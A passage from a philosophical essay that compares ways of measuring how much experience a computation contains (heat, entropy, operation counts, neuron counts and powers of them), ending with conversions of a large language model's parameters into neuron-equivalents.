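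That addition is doubtful even for humans. Dyson took Q to measure the complexity of the molecular structures involved in an act of awareness, but Krauss and Starkman point out that much of Q comes from functions that have little to do with thought. The 200 watts is the power used by the whole body. The brain's 20 watts would give a Q of only about 7 × 10²¹ bits. If whole-body power were the right measure, a person would have more experience per second when cycling uphill than at rest.

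### Paying for a computation without heat

The distinction between heat and entropy also came up in a debate about why nobody has seen any aliens. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) suggests that advanced civilisations may be waiting for the universe to cool. The Landauer limit falls with the temperature, and the universe should eventually settle at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, so a joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now.

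Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the relevant resource is negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, and erasing one bit uses one bit of it at any temperature. Two bodies at different temperatures have some negentropy, since an engine running between them can drive erasures until the temperatures are equal. A civilisation loses nothing by using this negentropy now instead of waiting. It has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter within reach and has let that matter come to equilibrium.

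*That is not dead* itself mentions that erasing bits need not use energy. A store of particles whose spins all point the same way is highly ordered, and a machine could in principle erase bits by scrambling the spins instead of releasing heat. The toothache program would go through the same steps and erase the same bits on such a machine as before, but the heat measure would give zero, while an entropy measure would not change.

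If experience is measured by the entropy a computation produces, the result depends on where the counting stops. A joule that leaves a chip as heat at 300 kelvin produces 1/300 of a joule per kelvin of entropy. When that joule eventually escapes into space at about 3 kelvin, the total rises to 1/3, a hundred times as much. The experience presumably doesn't grow a hundredfold as the heat leaves the planet, so the measure has to stop at the edge of the machine. That boundary is sensible, but someone still has to decide whether a chip's edge is its transistors, its case or the outlet of its cooling system.

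### Metabolism as a sign of processing

The best practical case for measuring experience by energy use comes from comparing brains. Tomasik, in *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?*, starts from the finding that small animals can generally see a light flicker at rates where larger animals see a steady glow. Their visual systems seem to run faster, so perhaps they have more experience per second. But larger brains may process each image more extensively. If the moral weight of a visual system depends on images per second multiplied by the complexity of the processing per image, it makes sense to look at the brain's energy use, which rises with both.

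Counting neurons would miss how often they fire. A neuron needs energy mainly to restore the balance of ions across its membrane after it fires or receives a signal, so a brain whose neurons fire more often uses more energy even if it has no more of them. According to one estimate Tomasik quotes, 47% of the energy used by grey matter goes into the pulses that neurons send, 34% into the effects of those pulses on the receiving cells, and only 13% into maintaining the voltage of neurons at rest. In another study he cites, metabolism and firing rates changed by about the same percentage.

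Tomasik compares metabolism to gross domestic product. GDP adds up very different goods by their prices. Metabolism similarly adds up very different kinds of brain processing by their use of ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. Both totals are crude. Metabolism, for example, counts the energy the cerebellum uses to coordinate movement the same as energy used for pleasure and pain, though only pleasure and pain seem to matter much for welfare.

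Measuring experience by metabolism instead of brain volume can noticeably change comparisons between animals. According to one study that Tomasik quotes, the energy a brain uses grows as its volume to the power of 0.86, so a brain with 1,000 times the volume would use only about 380 times the energy. But he also quotes a finding that each neuron uses roughly the same amount of energy whatever the size of the brain. If that holds generally, metabolism adds little to a neuron count when comparing species, and is more useful for comparing one brain at different times.

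Tomasik treats energy as a proxy throughout. The energy that a light-sensitive cell needs to transmit one bit varies about tenfold among four species of fly. He suggests that an animal with less efficient neurons might matter less than its metabolism implies, just as economists correct GDP for inflation. This correction makes sense only if the processing is what matters and the energy is a sign of it. If energy itself determined the amount of experience, an animal with inefficient neurons would have more experience.

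Energy use can be a useful proxy for experience in brains without being the right measure of it. Brains are all made of similar cells and evolved under pressure not to waste energy, so the energy they use roughly tracks the amount of processing they do, but this need not be true of chips.

### Waste

The chip machine releases 50 times as much heat as the brain while running the same toothache, so by the heat measure it contains 50 times as much pain. The same problem arises on ordinary hardware. The energy needed to switch a transistor is roughly proportional to the square of the supply voltage. If an engineer lowers the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 volts and keeps the clock speed the same, every gate still outputs the same 1s and 0s at the same times, but the switching releases about half as much heat. The heat measure therefore implies that the toothache now contains about half as much pain.

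Tomasik proposes a principle in *Which Computations Do I Care About* that would rule this out. If you can't subjectively tell which of two versions of your brain you are, both deserve equal moral weight. The person on the chip can't tell whether it runs at 1 volt or 0.7, so both versions would count equally. But the principle is too broad to settle the question alone, because it also excludes Bostrom's fractional pains, which the sufferer can't detect either.

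A better objection is that the pain in Bostrom's example shrinks because the gates become unreliable, so the machine is less clearly running the program. Lowering the voltage slightly on a chip with a comfortable safety margin doesn't have this effect. A defender of the energy view therefore needs to explain what the extra heat contributes. They can exclude the energy used by a kettle on the same power cable because the kettle isn't part of the computer, but they can't exclude the waste heat this way, because it comes from the transistors that do the computing.

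Brains can waste energy too. Tomasik points out on Reducing Suffering that a neuron that always fires uses far more energy than one that never fires, but conveys no more information, except perhaps through its timing. For example, if a neuron can fire once in each of 100 slots in a second, firing in every slot uses the energy of 100 pulses and conveys nothing, while firing in a random 5% of the slots uses the energy of about five pulses and conveys up to 29 bits.

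Steady firing can still carry information, however. A pain neuron might fire steadily through a minute of toothache, and this would be informative because the neuron would have been silent if the tooth had been healthy. A neuron that would fire whatever happened carries no information. Measuring energy use during the toothache wouldn't distinguish the two, since both use the same amount.

### Computing without erasing

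Heat is also a poor measure because a machine can do a great deal of computing while releasing very little heat. *That is not dead* describes the standard method for doing this. The computer stores every intermediate result instead of overwriting it, copies out the final answer, and then runs all its steps backwards to return its memory to its starting state. Any program can run this way, and only loading the input and writing the output have to release heat.

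At 1,000 bits per operation, storing everything that the limit machine normally erases during a minute of toothache would take 6 × 10¹⁹ bits, or 7.5 million terabytes, though other methods need less memory. In principle, the minute would then release almost no heat. By both the heat measure and the entropy measure, it would contain almost no pain, even though the program would still pass through every state of the toothache.

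One reply is that real minds can't avoid erasing information. Krauss and Starkman argue that a creature with a finite memory has to clear some of it whenever it takes in new information or starts a new calculation. They allow that a kind of existence, "even nirvana", might be possible without this, but they wouldn't call it life. *That is not dead* adds that correcting errors also requires erasure. These arguments show that a mind can't go on forever without releasing heat, but they don't rule out a brief experience, such as a minute of toothache, before it releases any.

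A technician can also delay the erasure. Suppose the computer runs the toothache program on Monday and keeps all the intermediate results. On Tuesday the technician either wipes the memory, which releases heat, or runs the program backwards, which releases almost none. If the heat determines the pain, then either the technician's choice on Tuesday determines whether the toothache hurt on Monday, or the pain occurs on Tuesday, while the technician wipes the memory.

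A defender of this view could accept that a completely reversible computation contains no experience. Ganesh lists several conditions for consciousness that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested, including "full participation in the thermodynamic Arrow of Time", by which Aaronson means constantly turning microscopic events into permanent records. A computation that someone can completely undo might not meet this condition. This position is coherent, but it only makes irreversibility a requirement for having any experience. It gives no reason to think that a machine that makes twice as many permanent records has twice as much experience.

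### Counting only the heat that the logic requires

The natural fix for the wasteful chip is to count only the heat that the logic requires. For the chip machine, that is 0.003 of its 1,000 watts, the same amount that the limit machine uses, so by this measure the two machines contain equal amounts of toothache.

The heat required to erase N bits is N kT ln 2. This depends on the temperature T, so a machine at 3 kelvin would contain a hundredth as much experience as one at 300 kelvin that erased the same number of bits. Dividing by T removes this difference and leaves N k ln 2. Since k ln 2 is a constant, the measure then just counts erased bits and no longer depends on the energy used.

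According to *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021), John von Neumann thought that every elementary step of computation had to use at least one bit of negentropy. If he had been right, measuring experience by the minimum energy a computation requires would have amounted to counting its operations. Landauer restricted the requirement to steps that erase information. A NOT-gate, which swaps 0 and 1, erases nothing, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND-gate does erase information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. With random inputs, it loses about 1.2 bits on average. A measure based on Landauer's minimum would therefore give some experience to the AND-gates in a program and none to the NOT-gates, which seems an odd distinction.

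The repair also loses the energy view's main practical advantage, because a power meter can't measure how many bits a chip erases. Counting erasures requires deciding which physical states represent bits, and nobody knows how to do this for a brain. At 300 kelvin, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, but the true number could be far lower.

The program doesn't determine the amount of experience either. Estimates of how many bits one floating-point operation erases differ about twentyfold between chip designs, so on this view two chips could do the same arithmetic and one could have about twenty times as much of an experience, such as toothache, as the other. A reversible chip would still have almost none, because it erases almost no bits.

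Counting the least heat that any machine would need to run the program might avoid this, but that minimum depends only on the input and the output, because every program has a reversible version. A minute of toothache that ends with the answer "yes" would then contain as much experience as a minute of long division with an equally long input and a one-bit answer.

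## The view that experience scales with the number of operations

If we count only the heat that the logic requires, an AND-gate has some experience and a NOT-gate has none. This view avoids that difference by counting every operation, whether or not it erases a bit. The amount of experience in a run would then be proportional to the number of operations, and wide wires and waste heat would add nothing. The three stylised machines each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would contain the same amount of toothache.

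One argument for this view compares the brains of different species. In a 2005 passage that Tomasik quotes on Reducing Suffering, the philosopher Peter Vallentyne says that humans presumably have a much greater capacity for pain and pleasure than mice, since we have more of the relevant neurons, neurotransmitters and receptors. Tomasik adds that humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents, and that our "hedonic hotspots", small regions involved in pleasure, are also about a thousand times larger. He takes this to mean that a bigger brain does more of the same kind of processing in parallel. Vallentyne himself counts parts, and his argument supports counting operations only because the extra neurons are active and so add processing.

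The view also fits the idea that experience is an activity of a machine rather than a property like its mass. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a stray bit flip changed the stored value of a mind's pleasure to the code that computers use for infinity. In another essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik doubts that the mind would feel infinite pleasure, because producing pleasure seems to take a lot of processing, which he calls "hedonic work", and storing a code takes almost none. He admits that this argument is speculative, and it concerns how intense a pleasure feels more than how much of it there is. If stronger pleasures take more operations, multiplying felt intensity by an operation count would count the same difference twice.

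Operations are also a convenient measure. Manufacturers rate chips by operations per second, and customers who rent computing are in effect buying operations. Shiller notes that earlier estimates of the scale of digital minds counted basic operations, which avoids deciding where one digital individual ends and another begins. But researchers still have to interpret the counts, for example by treating Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations as one second of human experience.

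### Steps instead of seconds

A program takes 6 × 10¹⁶ operations to produce a minute of toothache. A computer that is a thousand times as fast finishes the program in 0.06 seconds but performs the same number of operations, so on this view the run contains the same amount of pain. If the fast computer keeps going for a whole minute, the run contains a thousand minutes' worth of pain.

Tomasik gives the usual reason for counting steps, which is that if experience consists of operations, their speed sets its pace. A brain running at double speed then couldn't tell its one-minute toothache from a slower copy's two-minute one. He quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the legal puzzles this raises, such as how to apply a four-year prison sentence to an upload (a human brain copied into software) that runs a thousand times as fast as a brain. Four calendar years would feel like 4,000 years to the upload,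 while four subjective years would be over in a day and a half.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes Shiller asking whether an experience would stretch over the whole gap if someone paused the computation partway through it for 1,000 years. On this view, the pause adds nothing to the experience, because the computer performs no operations during it.

Mogensen disputes that subjective time is what matters. He separates how long a pain feels from how long the sufferer believes it lasted. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective time matters, it must be because of how the pain feels while it lasts. He then examines two theories of what that feeling of duration could be.

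According to cognitivism, events seem to slow down when your thoughts speed up relative to them. This would explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, though it took only seconds. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the person is thinking faster.

On the quantum theory of felt duration, experience is instead divided into frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more of them. Mogensen asks why more frames would make a pain worse. The most general explanation he can find is that we are briefly unconscious between frames, so packing them closer together fills more of each minute with pain. But then the pain is worse because it fills more clock time. This also limits how much worse it can get. If each frame lasts 10 milliseconds and is followed by a 30-millisecond gap, closing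 all the gaps makes the pain at most four times as bad.

Many people nevertheless think that speed can't matter, because of thought experiments like this one. Probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system during her life. After she dies, engineers use the recordings to simulate her life, in under an hour on some computers and over decades on others. Each simulated life feels the same from the inside, so it seems that each must contain the same amount of welfare.

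Mogensen rejects two arguments for this conclusion. One relies on the premise that experiences are equally good or bad if the subject can't tell them apart. As a counterexample, he imagines a mind with almost no memory that is in constant pain for one second in one case, and in the same pain for two seconds in another. If you pair each moment t of the shorter pain with moment 2t of the longer one, the mind can't tell the two moments in any pair apart, but the longer pain is surely worse.

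The other argument is that every simulation performs the same computation, and that the definition of a Turing machine doesn't mention how long a step takes. Mogensen replies that this omission is a well-known limitation of the model. Experience happens in time, and leaving time out of a description doesn't show that time is irrelevant.

Someone who counts operations can accept the two-second example. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, the longer pain takes twice as many operations, so it also counts as twice as much pain. If the longer pain is the same computation run at half speed, the number of operations is the same, and the two sides disagree about whether the longer pain is worse.

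Another of Mogensen's points is harder to answer. He argues that frames can't be the basic unit of pain because a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and such a mind has no sensible number of frames. Counting operations raises the same problem, since a mind that ran on smoothly varying voltages would have no elementary steps to count. The view would need either a different measure for such a mind or a reason to think it impossible.

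The main reply to Mogensen on the Effective Altruism Forum is a thought experiment that doesn't depend on a theory of computation. A commenter imagines two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other. He thinks any plausible theory should give both the same value. Mogensen answered that he has no positive argument against this and only denies that a timeless model of the mind supports it. So the intuition isn't refuted, but it has less support than many people assume. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of the paper, Mogensen puts the probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at 10–30%. The researcher Jason Schukraft had put it at 70%.

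A commenter on that summary pointed out that lowering a chip's clock speed lengthens the wait between bursts of signals without slowing the signals themselves. The wait seems to matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, the fast and slow simulations of Simone contain equal amounts of active time, and even someone who measures pain in clock seconds could count them equally.

This doesn't help if every process slows down together. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis that defends counting subjective time, imagines a warlock casting a slow-motion spell on an ordinary person. It argues that the person's experience must slow down along with the brain, because otherwise the person could experience a conversation before having it. This is a good argument that experience can run at different speeds, but it doesn't show that the slow version contains no more experience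 than the normal one.

In the 2023 working paper, Mogensen allows that neither clock time nor felt time might matter fundamentally. Longer pains might usually be worse because of some deeper property, which might depend only on the computation. The number of operations seems like a candidate, but it can vary enormously between machines that behave identically.

### The same behaviour with 2,000 times the operations

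Suppose the toothache program has to sort 1,000 warning signals by strength, so that the most urgent gets attention first. Each strength is a whole number between 0 and 65,535. An engineer has three choices to make:

- Each number fits into 16 bits, but the engineer can also store it in 64, with zeros in the other 48.
- The processor can run the program directly or through an interpreter, which is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. This interpreter needs ten instructions for each one it reads.
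- The program can use merge sort, which needs at most 10,000 comparisons, or bubblesort, which can need 500,000.

A *bit operation* is a step that acts on single bits. Comparing two numbers takes roughly one bit operation for each bit of their length, so a 16-bit comparison takes about 16. If each of the interpreter's instructions costs as much as a comparison, the worst-case totals are:

| | Merge sort | Bubblesort |
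|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, direct | 160,000 | 8 million |
| 64-bit, direct | 640,000 | 32 million |
| 16-bit, interpreted | 1.6 million | 80 million |
| 64-bit, interpreted | 6.4 million | 320 million |

All eight versions sort the signals into the same order, and the program then produces the same complaint about its tooth, word for word. But the largest total is 2,000 times the smallest. If sorting made up nearly all of the program's work, and a minute of toothache came to −240 in the most efficient version, it would come to −480,000 in the least efficient one.

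Choosing another unit changes the ratios. If you count instructions instead of bit operations, precision makes no difference, because a 64-bit processor can compare two numbers of either length in one instruction. If you count gates, the total depends on the circuit's design, because an engineer can use a single XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, or build one from four simpler gates. Some spacecraft computers do every calculation three times and take a majority vote, which triples the number of operations. Bostrom's twinned gates double the number, though he finds no extra experience in them.

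A defender could say that merge sort and bubblesort are different programs, so they may contain different amounts of experience. The choice of algorithm accounts for a factor of 50, but the remaining factor of 40 comes from the precision and the interpreter, which affect only how the machine runs the program. The measure therefore depends on the hardware, and the three stylised machines score equally only by stipulation.

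Tomasik argues that an inefficient brain shouldn't count for more in direct proportion to its extra steps, an objection that applies to the factor of 50. He compares brains to an audio program that could run on a hearing aid or on a powerful computer under Windows Vista. The Vista machine executes far more instructions to process the same sound. He suspects that human brains are also bulkier than necessary and carry the equivalent of old code, while evolution has made bee brains more efficient. If what matters is how many times an algorithm runs, the difference between humans and bees is smaller than a count of instructions would imply.

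One compromise is that extra operations add experience with diminishing returns rather than in direct proportion. Suppose the amount of experience is the square root of the number of operations. A machine that performs 100 operations then has 10 units of experience, and two such machines in sealed rooms have 20 in total. Counted as one machine that performs 200 operations, the pair has only about 14. The compromise therefore requires a rule for where one mind ends and another begins, which counting operations was supposed to make unnecessary.

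It might be better to ignore operations that don't contribute to the experience, such as the interpreter's bookkeeping. Tomasik thinks an unconscious process's method doesn't matter as long as it delivers the same result to the conscious part of the mind. On that view, bubblesort adds no experience if the sorting is unconscious. But he also thinks there is no sharp line between conscious and unconscious processing. In one sketch, a simple brain computes its suffering from heat, tissue damage and hunger in a few arithmetic steps. A more complex brain does much the same job with more than five times as many steps, because it averages several sensors and adjusts the result for stress and other factors. He is unsure whether all these extra steps should count as suffering.

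### Counting only the fewest operations

Another way to deal with waste is to count only the fewest operations that the task requires. A thousand different numbers to be sorted can come in 1,000! orders, and each comparison at best halves the number of orders that remain possible. Any method that relies on comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, in the worst case. Merge sort comes close to this, so the measure would exclude nearly all of bubblesort's extra work. But even for sorting, the minimum depends on which operations count, because a program can also sort numbers into piles digit by digit, without comparing any two of them.

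For most tasks, the minimum is much harder to find. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same output, so there is no general way to check that a faster program still does the same job. Some tasks have no minimum. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for certain tasks, any program can be replaced by another that is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. These theoretical obstacles don't apply to a mind with limited memory and a limited lifetime, but finding its minimum would still require searching through an astronomical number of possible circuits.

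A bigger problem is that the program that imitates someone with toothache in the fewest operations may feel nothing. A giant lookup table could store the right response to every possible input. For inputs of 1,000 bits it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a machine could find the right one in about 1,000 steps by following one of two branches for each bit. Tomasik thinks that such a table probably wouldn't be conscious, however convincingly it behaved, because it gets the answer without running the algorithm.

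A defender of this view could require the program to go through certain intermediate steps, such as registering the damage and directing attention to it. That would exclude the lookup table, but deciding which steps are essential would require a theory of consciousness, and anyone with one could count those steps directly.

Even if the minimum number of operations were known, it would be a property of the program, not the machine. If the toothache program needs at least M operations, a machine that runs it once using M operations and one that runs it once using 2,000M would contain the same amount of pain by this measure. The physical events would matter only for deciding whether a machine runs the program and how many times. Two runs would count as 2M, so the measure still needs a way to distinguish two runs from one run on a machine that performs every operation twice.

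## The view that counts neurons or their software equivalents

Anyone who counts operations has to decide what one operation is. Brains seem to have a natural unit, the neuron, and people who compare the welfare of different species have counted neurons for years. On this view, the amount of experience in a second of toothache is proportional to the number of neurons in the brain that feels it, or to some power of that number. Chips have no neurons, so applying the view to computers also requires a rule for how much software is equivalent to one neuron.

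### Why neurons became the yardstick

An economist who wants to include animals in a cost-benefit analysis needs a number for each species, and neuron counts are easy to find. The ranking they give also looks about right to most people, with humans first, then chimpanzees, dogs, chickens and fruit flies. Elephants are an exception because they have three times as many neurons as humans.

Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight* lists several writers who recommend counting neurons. The philosopher William MacAskill called the method "a very rough heuristic" in a draft of *What We Owe the Future*. Budolfson and Spears compared it to the way economists let consumption stand for human well-being. All of them treat the number as a proxy for something harder to measure.

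In practice, the count works as a multiplier. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken 220 million, so a human's welfare counts about 390 times as much. Suppose you can move either ten humans or 5,000 chickens two points up a ten-point welfare scale. The humans gain 20 units. The chickens gain 10,000 of their own, which come to about 25.6 human units, so you should help the chickens. (Shriver's version of this sum gives the chickens 12.8, half the correct figure, and therefore favours the humans.)

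### What more neurons might add

Shriver found few explicit arguments for the method, so he reconstructed the most plausible ones. One is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and that the welfare of more intelligent animals matters more. Both steps are doubtful. Bees have only about a million neurons, but they learn flexibly and even seem to play. Hardly anyone thinks a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even make pain easier to bear, since someone who knows a pain will end soon can take comfort in that.

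Another argument is that each neuron adds some consciousness, which would make a neuron count a physical measure of experience. Shriver has two objections. The weaker one is that a neuron relaying signals in a pain pathway could do the same job in a pleasure pathway, so an extra neuron is no more likely to add suffering than enjoyment. But the neurons could still determine how much experience there is, even if the whole system determines whether it is pleasant or painful.

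Shriver's better objection compares two small networks. The second replaces one of the first's direct connections with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The chain increases the number of neurons by 62.5%, but both networks produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Shriver finds it implausible that the second has 62.5% more moral weight, meaning that its welfare should count that much more in a decision.

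One reply is that evolution and development remove useless neurons, so such chains should be rare in real brains. This makes the count a better proxy for processing in animals, but anyone who gives this reply accepts that the processing is what matters. The reply also doesn't help with software, where a programmer can add as many useless relays as they like.

Extra neurons might also make an experience wider. An ache in both arms is worse than an equally intense ache in one, and a creature with a larger nervous system may have more places to hurt. This is a good reason to expect differences between species. But aching in two arms feels different from aching in one, whereas the amount of experience is supposed to vary even when the quality stays the same. So width gives no reason to think that two machines running the same toothache program contain different amounts of experience.

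A third argument is that each ability that matters for welfare needs a minimum number of neurons. Pain presumably requires a map of the body, a way of registering intensity and a connection to behaviour. This is surely true, but once an animal has enough neurons for pain, the argument gives no reason to think that doubling them doubles the pain. It also makes more sense to test for the abilities themselves, for example by checking whether an animal can learn that a choice no longer brings a reward.

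Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be only one of several indicators. Brain scans haven't shown a simple link between neuron numbers and felt pain, and the amount of information the relevant parts of the brain process per second seems more likely to matter. That amount also depends on firing rates, the number and strength of connections, and how far signals have to travel. Nobody can yet measure all of these for a whole brain, so a more accurate measure would be less convenient than a neuron count.

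The research organisation Rethink Priorities, which commissioned the work, also published a summary of it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader replied that government economists need figures they can put in a spreadsheet, and that nobody has tested most species for the abilities Shriver would rather use. This is a fair defence of neuron counts as a rough proxy, and Shriver agrees that they are better than giving animals no weight at all. Another reader, with a background in brain-inspired AI, supported Shriver by pointing out that the abilities of artificial networks also depend on how engineers connect the units, not just on how many there are.

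### Minds inside a brain

The remaining argument is that a larger brain may contain more minds. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules set out its two premises: some groups of neurons would be conscious if they operated alone, and anything that would be conscious alone is still conscious inside a larger conscious system. If both are true, your brain contains other subjects whose experiences you can't report.

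A thought experiment published by the philosopher Ned Block in 1978 gives the second premise some support. In it, a billion people in China use two-way radios to signal one another so that together they function like your brain for an hour. If functionalism is true, the whole system has your mental states. The people presumably stay conscious too, so one mind can be part of another.

Even someone who doubts the argument may have to give it a lot of weight, because the number of extra minds could be large. Suppose there is one mind for every 220 million neurons, about the number in a chicken's brain. A human brain would then contain about 390 minds. If each premise has a probability of 0.2, both are true with a probability of 0.04, and the expected number of minds is 0.04 × 390 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17.

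Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and a human brain could be divided into 8.6 million groups of 10,000. If you assign a probability of 0.2 to each premise and to the claim that groups this small are conscious, the expected number of minds in a human brain is about 68,800. With probabilities of 0.05, it is still 1,076. A chicken's brain also contains such groups, and with probabilities of 0.2 its expected number of minds is 177. The human number is about 389 times as large, which is almost exactly the ratio of their neuron counts.

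Fischer and colleagues don't recommend acting on this argument. According to functionalism, a state is a pain because of how it relates to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour. A clump of neurons deep in the brain is unlikely to have the right relations, however complicated its activity. Block's example doesn't solve this problem, because the people with the radios still have their own eyes, ears and hands. And even if a clump were conscious, it might not be in pain when you are.

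The number of minds also depends on how the brain is divided. Groups of 220 million neurons give 390 minds, and groups of 10,000 give 8.6 million. If overlapping groups count separately, there are far more. A human brain would still be conscious if it lost any single neuron, so it contains 86 billion slightly smaller systems that would each be conscious alone. Counting them all as separate minds seems absurd, but the argument needs an extra rule to exclude them.

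### Raising the number to a power

Many people who count neurons think that a chicken matters more than an insect, but not 2,000 times more. They can keep the count and change the formula to

weight = n^α

where n is the number of neurons. If α is 1, the weight is proportional to n. If α is less than 1, each extra neuron adds less than the one before, and if α is greater than 1, each adds more.

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik suggests raising the number of neurons to the power of 2/5. A human has about 10⁵ times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels that the human matters at most 10² times as much, and (10⁵)^(2/5) = 10². Since he chose the power to fit this judgement, the formula only extends the judgement to other animals and doesn't support it.

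The researcher Carl Shulman compared several such formulas in 2015, in a calculation that Fischer and colleagues cite. He used round figures of 100,000 neurons for a small insect, 200 million for a chicken and 3 billion for a cow. The table shows how many of the smaller animal would equal one of the larger, assuming a cockroach has a million neurons.

| | α = 2/5 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
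| Chicken and insect | 21 | 45 | 2,000 | 4 million |
| Cow and insect | 62 | 173 | 30,000 | 900 million |
| Human and cockroach | 94 | 293 | 86,000 | 7.4 billion |

The choice of the power α can reverse a decision. Suppose a farming practice harms either one chicken or 100,000 insects, and all of these animals can suffer. The insects together have 50 times the chicken's weight if α is 1, and more than 2,000 times if α is 1/2. If α is 2, the chicken has 40 times the weight of the insects together.

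People who think experience scales with a power of neuron count greater than one usually argue that experience comes from interactions between neurons. Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a telephone network grows with the square of the number of users, because the number of possible connections does. But Tomasik points out that a human neuron has only about 7,000 synapses on average. If neurons in larger brains don't have more synapses each, the number of actual connections grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

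Dividing a brain gives a better argument. If α is 2/5, dividing a human brain into a thousand small working brains multiplies the total weight by 63. Dividing it into 86 billion separate neurons multiplies the weight by 3.6 million, although disconnected neurons presumably have no experience at all. Even if α is 1, the disconnected neurons count for as much as the brain. If α is above 1, dividing the brain reduces the weight, but a huge network of randomly connected neurons would still get an enormous weight, so the problem may be counting neurons at all.

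The case for powers below one is that large brains do many of the same things as small ones. Tomasik quotes the biologists Chittka and Niven, who say that larger brains repeat the same circuits more often, which adds precision and detail but probably few new kinds of behaviour. In one survey he cites, observers listed 59 distinct behaviours for honeybee workers, 22 for moose and 123 for bottlenose dolphins. These counts depend on how finely observers divide behaviour, but they don't grow in proportion to the number of neurons.

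Tomasik also argues that a large brain doesn't respond to injury the way many small brains would. Suppose a rat's brain contains a thousand parts, each as complex as an insect's brain. When the rat hurts itself, its high-level systems respond with suffering, but many of the parts keep passing signals as before. An injured insect's whole brain may be involved in its response. If so, the rat would suffer less than a thousand times as much as the insect.

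Tomasik suggests that the harm of an injury grows as the 5/6 power of brain size. His example is a human brain made of a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are suffering at any moment. A punch in the face raises this to 200,000, and the increase of 100,000 equals 1,000,000^(5/6). One example doesn't establish the exponent, because the punch affects a tenth of the parts, and if it did so in every brain, the harm would be exactly proportional to size. Tomasik calls the numbers contrived, and he thinks that the suffering in a whole life is closer to proportional to brain size, because all the parts suffer at one time or another.

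At the extreme where α is 0, every brain has the same weight. Tomasik makes this more attractive by comparing a man doing jumping jacks with a snail that gets an electric shock. The man's knee sends 50 "ouch" messages while his brain produces 500 "I like this" messages, so he barely notices the pain. The snail also gets 50 "ouch" messages, but only five "I like this" messages, and recoils at once. If pain depends on this balance, a small brain could suffer as much as a large one. But the same reasoning would apply to a branch predictor, a simple circuit in a processor that guesses which instruction comes next. It can only be right or wrong, so every wrong guess would be the worst thing that could happen to it. Tomasik finds this absurd and prefers a weight that rises gradually with brain size.

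### How many neurons is a language model?

Shriver's report doesn't cover AI. Applying the view to a computer requires a *neuron-equivalent*, the amount of hardware or software that matches one biological neuron. There are at least three ways to define it, and they give very different results for Llama-3 405B, Meta's language model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Shiller uses this model as one possible benchmark for a digital mind because the makers of the leading commercial models don't publish such details.

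The simplest conversion treats each parameter as a synapse. *Hostages* (2026) notes that people often compare the two. The human brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses come to about 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. At that ratio, 405 billion parameters are equivalent to between 35 million and 350 million neurons, compared with about 70 million in a mouse.

But one synapse may be equivalent to many parameters. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) argues that because biological neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones, human-level intelligence might take 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. If 10¹⁸ parameters match a human brain, the Llama model is equivalent to only 35,000 neurons. And however many parameters match a synapse, counting them doesn't measure activity. The model has as many parameters when it is stored on a disk as when it is running a thousand conversations.

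The second conversion compares operations. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second for the brain works out to about 11,600 per neuron. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so at 100 tokens a second the Llama model performs 8.1 × 10¹³ operations a second, equivalent to about 7 billion neurons. Shiller gives 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which would be equivalent to nearly 70 billion neurons, but that figure is ten times what his own formula yields. At ten tokens a second, the same model would be equivalent to about 700 million neurons.

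Counting signals at synapses gives a similar result. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that a neuron in the brain fires 0.7 times a second on average, and compares each signal that crosses a synapse to one multiplication. With the same range of synapses, that is 800 to 8,000 multiplications per neuron per second. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication per token, which comes to about 4 × 10¹³ multiplications a second, or the equivalent of 5 billion to 50 billion neurons. These numbers are much higher than those from the first conversion because the model uses every parameter 100 times a second, while an average synapse receives a signal less than once a second.

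The third conversion is based on how much software it would take to replace a neuron. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, found that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to reproduce how one cortical neuron turns inputs into outputs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this research for a figure of 1,000 artificial neurons to one biological neuron.

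The number of artificial neurons in the Llama model has to be estimated from its parameter count. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) counted 694,400 in the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 2,243 connections each. Smaller versions had fewer connections per neuron. If connections per neuron keep rising with model size, the Llama model has at most 180 million artificial neurons, equivalent to 180,000 biological ones, which is fewer than a cockroach has.

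| Conversion | Neuron-equivalents | Share of a human brain |
|---|---|---|
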